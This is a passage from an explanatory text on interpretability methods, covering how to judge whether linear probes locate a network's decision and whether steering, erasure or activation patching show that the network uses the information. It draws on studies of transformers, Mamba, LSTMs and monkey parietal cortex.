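The first step is to plot a learning curve at the single site. If the score is still rising as training data is added, its current value is weak evidence of how the decision is arranged. In the table above, the curves for the fully readable site and the weak site both rise, but they approach different limits. Where collecting enough data is impractical, researchers can reduce the number of activations, for instance to the directions with the most variance. They have to choose these directions without the test data, and they may discard the ones that carry the decision if those account for little of the variance.

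Once the learning curve is flat, researchers can widen the probe in steps, for example to the neighbouring tokens, then the whole layer, then several layers. Each width needs its own learning curve and regularisation penalty. It also needs an input baseline of the same width, as in the comparison of 1×1 and 3×3 probes in Sokoban, because a wider probe may simply cover more of the input.

If the score rises, researchers can then test which sites contributed. Removing a site changes the number of weights as well as the information. A fairer comparison keeps the site but replaces its activations with those from randomly chosen other examples, in both the training and the test data. The probe then has as many weights as before but can learn nothing from that site. This test can be misleading when several sites hold copies of the same information, because scrambling one copy leaves the others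 intact. Researchers should therefore also scramble groups of sites and score each site alone.

Another kind of scrambling can show how the sites work together. If researchers exchange a site's activations only between examples with the same choice, the site predicts the choice as well as before, but its noise becomes independent of the noise at the other sites. With 16 independent weak sites, a probe retrained on the scrambled data would still score 84%. With 16 copies of one weak site, the score would rise from 60% to 84%, because the copies would no longer share the same noise. With an exclusive-or code, even a non-linear probe would fall to chance. These scores are useful only for diagnosis, because the scrambling uses the labels.

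Finally, if the wider probe finds nothing, researchers can plant a signal to find out what it would have missed. The signal should have the form they suspect, because detecting a strong signal at one site doesn't show that the probe could detect a weak one spread over 16 sites.

| Single-site learning curve | Wider probe | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Still rising | Any result | Undecided, more data needed |
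| Flat and high | No gain, other sites low | Localised at this site |
| Flat and high | No gain, other sites also high | Copied, or the label is too easy to predict |
| Flat and low | Jumps when one site is added, and that site alone scores as high | Held at the added site |
| Flat and low | Rises gradually as sites are added | Spread thinly, or ingredients that the probe combines |
| Flat, at chance | Linear probe at chance, non-linear probe well above its input baseline | Coded jointly, or computed by the probe |
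| Flat and low | No gain, planted signal found | No signal of the planted form and strength at these sites, other forms undecided |
| Flat and low | No gain, planted signal missed | Undecided, the wider probe is too insensitive |

Under two of these readings, the network may have already made the decision or may only have gathered the information needed to make it. More probe data cannot settle this, because the probe would score the same in either case. Researchers then have to find out what the sites contain and which of them the network depends on.

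### A navigation network that stores results in its record

Fang and Rajan did this for their navigation network. In each new grid, every square had a new random code of ten numbers, so the network had to work out the layout from its record of an earlier walk. Each token in the record represented one step of that walk and had no access to the later token for the agent's current square. The record could therefore store results about squares from the walk, but nothing that depended on where the agent was now.

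Fang and Rajan trained linear decoders on about 540 tasks and tested them on about 60 others. By layer 2, the decoders could recover the agent's position from its current-state token with a total error of less than one square. They could also accurately recover the angle from the agent to the reward. The tokens of the record contained the same kinds of information about their own squares, including the angle from each square to the reward.

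To find out where the network needed the record, Fang and Rajan stopped the current-state token from attending to all the tokens that involved a particular square, in one layer at a time. In layers 1 and 3, this hardly affected the network's choice. In layer 2, the network performed worse if the blocked square was close to the agent or the reward, but not if it was partway between them. They concluded that layer 2 compares the positions of the agent and the reward to find the angle, and that the network then moves in that direction.

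On this account, the network combines information from several tokens at the current-state site in layer 2. A probe for the move should succeed there, but the main decoding results are for position and angle, not the chosen move. The small effects in layers 1 and 3 are also compatible with copying, because blocking one square leaves its neighbours available, which may hold almost the same information.

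The network may not need the angles stored in the record. A token from before the first reward can't encode the direction to the reward, because it draws only on earlier tokens. Yet the network did equally well from squares the agent had visited only before finding the reward and from squares it had visited only afterwards. The network evidently doesn't need a stored angle for the agent's own square, even though a probe can often find one.

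The record seems to matter more in a second task, where the network navigated a maze shaped like a binary tree. The maze had seven levels and 127 places, with the reward at the end of one branch. The best move is left or right at the six places on the path from the root to the reward, and back towards the root everywhere else except at the reward. A probe that always predicted "back" would therefore match the best move about 95% of the time if all places were equally common, so researchers need to score the six places separately.

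Fang and Rajan found two facts in the tokens of the record. One was whether the recorded step lay on the path between the root and the reward, in either direction. The other was which action would undo the step. For example, if the agent once walked back from the left branch, "left" would undo that step. Together, these facts give the right answer for an agent at a junction on the path.

They then restricted what the current-state token could attend to in the last layer. The token's output did not change when it could attend only to record tokens that involved the agent's current place. Nor did it change when they kept only the steps on the path towards the reward, or only those on the path away from it. The output got worse when they kept only steps that were off the path. Steps in either direction along the path are therefore enough in the last layer, so the record contains more than one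 usable version of the answer.

Before that layer, a probe on the current-state token could score low even with unlimited data, because the answer is still in the record. A probe on a fixed position in the record could also fail. The agent may have passed the relevant junction at step 40 in one maze and at step 600 in another, so no single position always holds the answer. Researchers would have to choose the record token to probe by its content, picking the one that involves the agent's current place and lies on the path. A wide probe with separate weights for every position would have to learn this rule separately for each position, which would take a lot of data.

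### A state split between positions

Language models can also split an intermediate result between tokens so that neither part reveals the answer. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow three or five objects through a sequence of rearrangements and give their order after each one. The main experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and sequences of 100 rearrangements.

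The models seemed to combine the rearrangements in blocks rather than apply them one by one. In the idealised version of this method, each position starts with its own rearrangement. After one layer it holds the combined effect of the last two, after two layers the last four, and after l layers the last 2^l. After three layers, position 8 therefore holds the order after all eight rearrangements. After only two layers, position 4 holds the effect of the first four rearrangements and position 8 holds the effect of the last four.

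If the rearrangements are random and all equally likely, neither half alone gives any information about the final order. Whatever the last four did, the first four could have left the objects in any order. A probe on either position would therefore perform at chance. A linear probe on both positions would also perform at chance because, as with exclusive-or, the final order is uncorrelated with either half alone. A non-linear probe could combine the halves, but it would then be doing the computation that the next layer does.

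Li and colleagues probed each position separately. The accuracy of the probes rose roughly exponentially with depth, as the block method predicts, and longer sequences became readable only in deeper layers. In the idealised version, a probe at layer 5 could read the order after each of the first 32 rearrangements and would have to guess for the other 68. With three objects there are six possible orders, so its average accuracy would be

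0.32 + 0.68/6 = 0.43

This 43% would be a mixture of complete and unfinished answers. Plotting accuracy against position would show this, and more training data would not raise the score.

Li and colleagues supported this account by copying activations between runs that differed only in their first rearrangement. In deeper layers, they had to copy more positions from the start of the sequence to change the final answer, as expected if the effect of the first rearrangement moves to later positions as the blocks grow. They caution that a model using this method must show such patterns, but that the patterns don't prove a model uses it.

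Some models first computed the parity of the order of the objects, meaning whether an even or odd number of swaps produces it. In these models, parity was linearly readable in earlier layers than the full order. With three objects, parity reduces the six possible orders to three, so a probe for the full order could be right a third of the time before the model had finished computing it. The sequence of the training data alone could determine whether a model computed parity first. A finding about how one network reaches its answer may therefore not apply to another with the same design and task.

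In some models that didn't take the shortcut, linear probes couldn't read parity at any layer. In the last layer, however, a linear probe could read the full order, which determines parity. A parity probe has to separate all the even orders from all the odd ones with a single boundary, which may be impossible even when each order is easy to identify. If a probe for a broad category fails, a probe for the individual options is worth trying before looking for the decision at other sites.

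### Readable at every site

Uniformly high scores can look like copying when the probes have only detected an obvious difference between the examples. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. The test used 250 questions about whether a set of walking directions leads back to the start, and 250 about whether a logical expression is true. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt had to distinguish the two kinds. It scored 100% on held-out questions in all 32 layers.

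The two kinds of question use different words, such as "left" and "forward" in one and "True" and "and" in the other, so the label can be read directly from the input. Zhang and colleagues therefore concluded that the probe gave no information about location. A learning curve or a wider probe wouldn't help, because the score can't rise any further.

Zhang and colleagues removed the single direction in the activations that best separated the model's text and image tokens. At layer 5, this lowered accuracy on the walking questions by 27.6 percentage points in one run and 13.2 in another. At layer 20, it had no clear effect. Accuracy before the larger drop was 42%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing "yes" or "no", so some of the drop may reflect answers in the wrong form rather than lost knowledge of the route. Even so, the two layers clearly differ in a way that the probe could not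 detect.

Making the probe weaker helped only a little. Zhang and colleagues reduced each vector to a single number, its component along the direction they had removed. A probe on that number scored 100% at layer 5 and averaged 68% over the last 16 layers. But random directions also separated the two kinds of question well, and in the first 16 layers the removed direction was never more than 1.5 standard deviations better than the random ones.

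A further test used only the walking questions, with the probe predicting whether the route ended ahead of the start or behind it. At layer 5 the probe scored 84%, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. This label can't be read from the type of question, so it is a better test of whether the model tracks the route. It still isn't a reliable guide to where in the network this happens. In eight of the ten models tested, the label was easiest to read at the embedding layer, before the model should have worked out the route, which suggests that the probe was using surface features of the prompt.

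A signal can also become more evenly spread without becoming weaker at each site. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recognise eight kinds of step in a model's mathematical reasoning, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. Only a few tokens in each passage carried a strong signal in early layers, but the signal extended over more of the passage in middle and late layers. Probes that read only the middle token of each passage worked best in the middle layers. This fits the signal being copied to more tokens better than it fits the signal being spread thinly across them.

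Part of that success came from the words in the passages. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier that saw only the text had an average AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.937 for a probe on each passage's averaged activations. Jeong and colleagues therefore have evidence that the probe detects more than vocabulary, but a token's activations can be informative about a passage simply because nearby words are informative.

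Claims of copying across layers need particular care, because a transformer passes its residual stream from each layer to the next. In another model, Emu3, Zhang and colleagues found that removing a similar direction in either the first eight layers or the last eight damaged spatial reasoning, with very similar effects across tasks. This result fits better with a single signal that passes through both groups of layers, and is lost if removed in either, than with the redundant copies they suggest. If either copy were enough, removing just one should do little harm. The late effect also disappeared when they recalculated the direction from real images instead of random image tokens, while the early one remained.

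## Does the network act on what the probe reads?

To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's choice changes. They can add the direction the probe found, erase it, or swap in activations from another run.

### Adding a direction

To steer a network, researchers take a direction v, such as a probe's weights for "left", and add a multiple of it to the activations at a site:

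h′ = h + αv

The rest of the network then runs as usual. If the output changes to "left" far more often than it does with random vectors of the same length, some later part of the network responds to v. Barez and colleagues accept this as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of how the network chooses. The added vector may affect several features at once, or change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

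A direction can track a network's choice, and change that choice when added, even if the network never uses the direction to choose. Suppose a site contains two numbers, a and b. In ordinary runs, a is +1 when the network goes left and −1 when it goes right, but no later layer reads it. The other number, b, is always zero in ordinary runs, but a positive value would make the later layers choose "left". Researchers searching for a direction that both tracks and changes the choice may find one that combines a and b equally. It tracks the choice because of a, and adding it turns the network left because of b. Barez and colleagues and *Refit the Probe* both cite 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues showing that interventions can succeed through a dormant pathway of this kind.

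The size of the push also matters. If the component along v normally stays between −2 and 2, adding 20 puts the network in a state it never reaches in ordinary runs, so its response is weak evidence of how it behaves in them. Steering is therefore most informative when it keeps the activations within their usual range and changes them at only one site. The experiments on answers and tool calls did not meet the second condition, because steering continued while the model wrote.

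### Erasing a direction

Erasure looks like a stricter test, because it asks whether the network can do without the information. If w is a probe's weight vector, scaled to a length of 1, researchers subtract the component of the activations along it:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Researchers often conclude that the network needed the information if performance drops a lot, and that it didn't if performance doesn't drop. Both conclusions assume that the information is gone.

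*Refit the Probe* gives a simple example in which erasing a probe's direction doesn't remove the variable the probe reads. Suppose a site contains the same variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first number. Erasing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the later layers read the first number, performance collapses even though y is still available. If they read the second, performance stays the same even though the network depends on y.

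One can check for this by training a new probe on the activations after the erasure. *Refit the Probe* applies this check to five types of network on three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones so far (parity), following three objects through a series of rearrangements, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. With four training runs for each combination of network and task, the new probe's score was within 0.02 of the original probe's score in 58 of 60 cases.

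On parity and the rearrangements, erasing one direction reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%. On these tasks, the probes worked best at the last layer, from which the network computes its output. The network has to use the information there, so a drop near zero is clearly a false negative. On the bracket task, erasing one direction reduced accuracy by close to a third, although the new probe did as well as before. That drop shows that the network relied on a particular form of the information, even though the information itself was still there.

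An erasure test can also be uninformative because the erasure removes almost nothing. In a pretrained version of Mamba, a non-transformer language model, activations varied no more along the probe's parity direction than along a random one. Erasing that direction reduced performance by 0.02%, which doesn't show whether the model used parity.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can find

A more thorough method already existed. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a language model's activations and measured how the model's own behaviour changed. They used a procedure called iterative nullspace projection:

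1. Train a linear probe and erase its direction.
2. Train a new probe on what remains and erase its direction too.
3. Continue until no linear probe beats chance.
4. Erase all these directions while the model runs.

According to the summary in *Decodability is Not Causality*, Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the property is to the task.

*Refit the Probe* uses the same procedure, erasing at most 100 directions from vectors of 128 numbers, and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from erasing the same number of random directions. The table gives the average results for parity, where chance is 50%. The loss is the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that erasure removed.

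| Network | Directions erased | Accuracy of a new probe | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 65.6% | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Mamba | 72 | 51.2% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | 100 | 85.9% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| GRU | 100 | 64.6% | 77.9% | 2.4% |

The paper concludes that the networks depend heavily on representations that had seemed inert when only one direction was erased. The evidence for Mamba-2 is convincing, since after the erasure a new probe scored close to chance and the network lost nearly all its performance. This result was also nearly inevitable, because all the Mamba-2 erasures were at the last layer, and a linear output layer can't extract parity from a vector if no linear probe can.

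The LSTM result is harder to interpret because, after the erasure, a new probe could still identify parity 85.9% of the time, yet the network had lost almost all its advantage over guessing. A lack of information alone can't explain that loss, so the erasure must also have disturbed the form in which the network reads parity. *Refit the Probe* identifies the same problem in erasing a single direction.

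One of the four Mamba runs shows the opposite pattern. Erasing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, but the network's performance didn't change. This is odd at the last layer, because a linear output layer would itself be nearly a linear probe. Either the new probe failed to learn, or parity survived in a form that becomes linearly readable only after the network rescales the vector.

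The bracket results are more informative, because the erasures were mostly at earlier layers. Erasing 32 directions from the first layer of the transformer reduced its performance above chance by 83%, compared with 4% for random directions. But after 100 directions were erased, a new probe was still right 31.4% of the time, well above chance for a task with 11 possible answers. The information is even harder to erase from larger models. In two pretrained models with vectors of 768 numbers, only 4 of 16 erasures brought probe accuracy down to chance within the limit of 256 directions.

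An erasure can also remove too much. *Decodability is Not Causality* cites work by Canby and colleagues, who argue that an intervention should remove all of the target property and leave unrelated information alone. Erasing random directions tests whether the network still works after losing that many dimensions, but not whether the directions erased for the target property also carried other information the network needed. Erasing an unrelated variable that probes can read equally well would be a better control.

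The layer with the most accurate probe may also be the wrong place to intervene. In a version of Pythia-160M fine-tuned on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at the last of the 12 layers, but erasing its direction had the largest effect four layers earlier, where it reduced performance by 30.2 percentage points. In the pretrained Mamba, the same erasure reduced performance by 0.7 points at the layer with the most accurate probe and by 46.3 points four layers before it. Because these figures come from erasing single directions, they show where the network is most sensitive to a change in the form of the information, but they don't show where it depends on that information most.

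### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching, or swapping, copies all the activations at a site from one run (the source) into another, so it doesn't require finding the right directions. If the output changes to the source's choice, the copied activations were enough to cause the change, but the experiment doesn't show which part of them mattered.

In the grid example, a swap at the agent's square is bound to work after the last layer. It is also almost bound to work before the first layer, because there it changes the agent's position in the input. Swaps between these points are more informative because they show how early the chosen move carries over with the swap, while the network can still use the other tokens.

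Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared swaps with linear probes in a 12-layer vision Transformer trained to count between one and ten black shapes. The network divides an image into patches and has one token for each patch. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the patches and provides the network's answer. The network was correct on every training and test image.

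In one pair of images, the source contained shapes A and B, and the other image contained only A. Replacing the token for A in the second image with the one from the source changed the network's count from one to two in the middle layers, even though the patch with A looked the same in both images. Linear probes on such object tokens still predicted the count poorly in these layers. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but swapping an object token no longer had any effect.

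The CLS token also showed a mismatch. A probe could read the count from it with more than 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the network is still adding information from the object tokens to CLS in the middle layers, so an early swap doesn't last.

One study, which tested 20 pairs of images, concludes that a token can contain readable information that the network doesn't use, and that a token with little readable information can still influence the answer. The results support the general point, but the evidence for both claims is less clear-cut than it looks.

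Object tokens in the last layer can't affect the answer, because it comes from CLS. Slightly earlier in the network, a probe could read the count from both object and background tokens. Swapping one token leaves the others unchanged, so the lack of an effect may only mean that the network has other copies of the count. Swapping all the patch tokens together would show whether the network uses them as a group.

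The low probe scores in the middle layers may be partly due to too little training data. The dataset had 750 training images, and each token had 768 dimensions. If the probes used this training set, they had fewer examples than dimensions. The same amount of data was enough for the CLS token, but the count may be encoded more weakly in the object tokens.

Another explanation is that these tokens contain some of the information used to compute the count, but not the total itself. In one test, the source image had four shapes and the other image had only one of them. Replacing that shape's token in the middle layers with the one from the source image raised the answer from one to two, not four. The token seems to have given the later layers information that there were more shapes, but not how many. A probe for the exact count should do badly on such a token, even though changing the token changes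 the answer.

### Matching brackets

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies a task in which the necessary information is known exactly. Transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer learned to continue sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the network needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. The networks closed at least 98.2% of brackets correctly when the opening bracket was ten or more positions back.

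Probes could also partly read from the activations the depth of nesting and the distance between two brackets in the tree formed by the nesting. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depths and 0.35 with the true distances. A network that tracks the structure of the sequence could plausibly use either quantity.

Sharma and colleagues erased the directions that these probes used. They also blocked attention to the matching open bracket from the position where the closing bracket had to go. The figures below are drops in accuracy on the distant brackets. The two results for blocked attention come from harder versions of the task.

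| Intervention | Drop, in points | Same intervention at random, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Erase 2 distance directions | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| Erase 8 distance directions | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| Erase 32 distance directions | 45.8 | 75.1 |
| Block the link to the matching bracket | 96.7 | 1.4 |

Erasing depth also had no effect in the harder versions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on the attention link and that depth and distance are readable but not needed for the prediction.

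The evidence about the link is strong. In the trained networks, the second attention layer gave the matching bracket at least 98% of its attention, and blocking a random link hardly mattered. Swapping activations into a run with the wrong opening bracket also supports this. At the closing position, swaps before the second attention layer repaired almost none of the errors, while swaps after it repaired all of them. Sharma and colleagues call the perfect score after that layer an "architectural identity", since the rest of the computation must then reproduce the correct output. The useful evidence is therefore the failure of the earlier swaps, which shows that the closing position did not yet contain the answer.

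The evidence against depth and distance is weaker. The researchers do not report training new probes after the erasures, so both quantities may have survived in other directions. The distance probe was also less accurate than always guessing the average distance.

A further test suggests that the erasures were incomplete. A linear probe on the activations identified the type of the most recent open bracket with 100% accuracy, and the network needs this information to close the bracket. Yet erasing the probe's direction did much less damage than blocking the link. Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that the network uses the information in its attention pattern, not in the residual stream. Incomplete erasure is a more likely explanation, because the output layer reads the residual stream, so the answer has to be there by the end.

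The network may use the depth and distance directions earlier in the computation. The probes read the activations after the last layer, when attention has already found the matching bracket. When the researchers removed the corresponding directions from the vectors that attention uses to choose where to look, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, out of a maximum of 1. They removed 8, 16 or 32 of the vectors' 64 dimensions and report no random control for this test, so the damage may not be specific to depth or distance. Still, the result makes it unsafe to conclude that the network doesn't use these directions.

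The researchers also trained four networks of the same design to match a verb to its subject when other nouns came between them. In three, blocking one link in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also had a partial route through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both routes. Anyone who tested only the second layer would have underestimated how much that network depended on attention to the subject.

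### Splitting a probe into features

A single probe direction can combine information that the network uses with information that it ignores. *Decodability is Not Causality* separates the two with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ Σ f_i d_i

Each direction d_i is called a feature, and f_i measures how active it is. The autoencoder has many more features than the vector has numbers, but only a few are active for any one input. Researchers often find that individual features correspond to recognisable concepts, though this isn't guaranteed.

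The study used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an autoencoder of 16,384 features at layer 20. The model was told to respond incorrectly and then judged factual statements as true or false. The probe's direction separated true statements from false ones. The researchers ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's, and again by how much a small change in the feature would alter the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 12 of their top 100.

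They then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting each feature's contribution, f_i d_i, from the activations, and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect of a small change | 5.4% | 0.06 |
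| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe shifted its score about three times as much as the features high on both rankings, but changed only half as many answers, so part of what the probe read had little influence on the model.

But the gap between reading and use looks smaller in the top row. Alignment doesn't reflect how active a feature is, so the researchers also selected features by their contribution to the probe's score. Removing these changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as the 18.1% that changed when they erased the whole probe direction, so the features that mattered most to the probe did affect the model's behaviour. The researchers accept that the problem lies in judging features by alignment alone. When they chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference between shared features and those important only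 to the probe was also modest, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

Removing the shared features mostly changed answers from "True" to "False". In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed this way and only 4 changed the other way. The removal seems to have taken away a bias towards "True" rather than reversed the model's decision.

The probe tracked whether a statement was true, not which answer the model chose. Its direction separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98, but the model answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements and was right only 40% of the time. So the intervention shows that information about truth influences the answer, but the answer must depend mostly on something else.

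### Silencing part of the brain

Neuroscientists met the same problem in LIP, the area whose activity tracks a monkey's decision about moving dots. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion. They measured how well single neurons' activity predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was the same. The average score was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT, with 0.5 being chance.

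The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, and confirmed with electrodes that the neurons had stopped firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant over 21 sessions. The monkeys could apparently do without LIP, even though their choices were easier to predict from LIP than from MT.

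Silencing LIP did affect behaviour when the monkeys could freely look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the one on the side opposite the silenced area about 9% less often than before. Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that other areas were compensating during the motion task, but found no recovery within or across sessions, and no clear effect even when both targets were on the side that depended most on the silenced area. They concluded that LIP doesn't seem critical for these decisions, but acknowledged that it might contribute alongside other areas that can replace it.

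Zhou and Freedman (2019), in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*, replied that the earlier work had tested the area's role in deciding where to move, but not in evaluating what the animal sees. Katz and colleagues had placed a target, not the moving dots, in the part of the visual field affected by the drug, and had noted that placing the dots there was untested.

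Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced a volume about 1.5 times as large as in the earlier experiments and analyzed the earliest trials separately. In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had mostly gone by 500, although the neurons remained silent, so an average over a whole session could easily hide it. In three of the monkeys, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiments left enough of LIP working for the brain to compensate faster.

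This reply shows that LIP can influence decisions, but not that it adds up the evidence. The main effect was a bias towards one side, and the effects on sensitivity were inconsistent. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* contrasts this with silencing the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, which slowed the monkeys' decisions as if they needed more evidence before stopping.

Erasure is easier to interpret than silencing a brain area, because a network with frozen weights can't learn to compensate over hundreds of trials. But the network can still have a second route available from the start, as the fourth verb-matching network did. So even if erasing a site changes nothing, the network may normally use that site.

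### Testing for a decision at the agent's square

Suppose that a probe at the agent's square in layer 2 of the grid network predicts the chosen move. Swapping the activation there is a good test of whether the network acts on what the probe reads, because the swap could fail to change the move: layer 3 can still use the record of the earlier walk.

Researchers could start by swapping the whole vector between runs in which the agent is on the same square but the network chooses different moves. The network should then output the source run's move, even when that move was a mistake. If it does so only when the source run's move was better, the site may contain information about the correct move instead of the network's choice. Swapping vectors at the tokens of the record, both one at a time and in groups, should not change the move.

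If this works, the next step is to swap only what the probe reads:

h′ = h + P(h_s − h)

Here h_s is the vector from the source run, and P keeps only the part of a vector that affects the differences between the probe's four scores. That part has at most three dimensions. The swap leaves the rest of the vector at the site unchanged. If the output still follows the source's move, the probe has found directions that can change the choice. The whole-vector swap has to come first because a partial swap can change the output through a number that is always zero in ordinary runs, as in the example with a and b. Swapping the whole vector would leave that number at zero.

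Even a successful partial swap may have transferred an input to the decision, such as the reward's direction, rather than the decision itself. A wall can help distinguish the two. Suppose the reward is to the right in the source run, the way is clear and the network chooses "right". In the other run, there is a wall immediately to the agent's right. If the swap transfers only the reward's direction, layer 3 can combine it with the record's information about the wall and choose a detour. If the swap transfers the chosen move, the network should try to walk into the wall. A detour is less conclusive, since layer 3 might also override a move that had already been chosen.

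These swaps would show that the site can control the move. To test whether the network depends on the site, researchers can replace the same component with one from a randomly chosen run. This removes the information about the move while keeping values along those directions within their usual range. Researchers should then train new probes at the site and at layer 3. If the new probe at the site still succeeds, the removal was incomplete. If it fails but the network chooses as before, and the move is readable again at layer 3, the network has another route to the decision. The agent's square would then contain a usable copy of the move, but it would not be the only place that holds the decision.

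The strongest result would be that the network makes the swapped move into the wall, does no better than chance when the component comes from a random run, and is unaffected by the same swaps at other tokens. This would be good evidence that the network represents its decision at the agent's square by layer 2 and acts on it, though only for this network and the kinds of grid tested.
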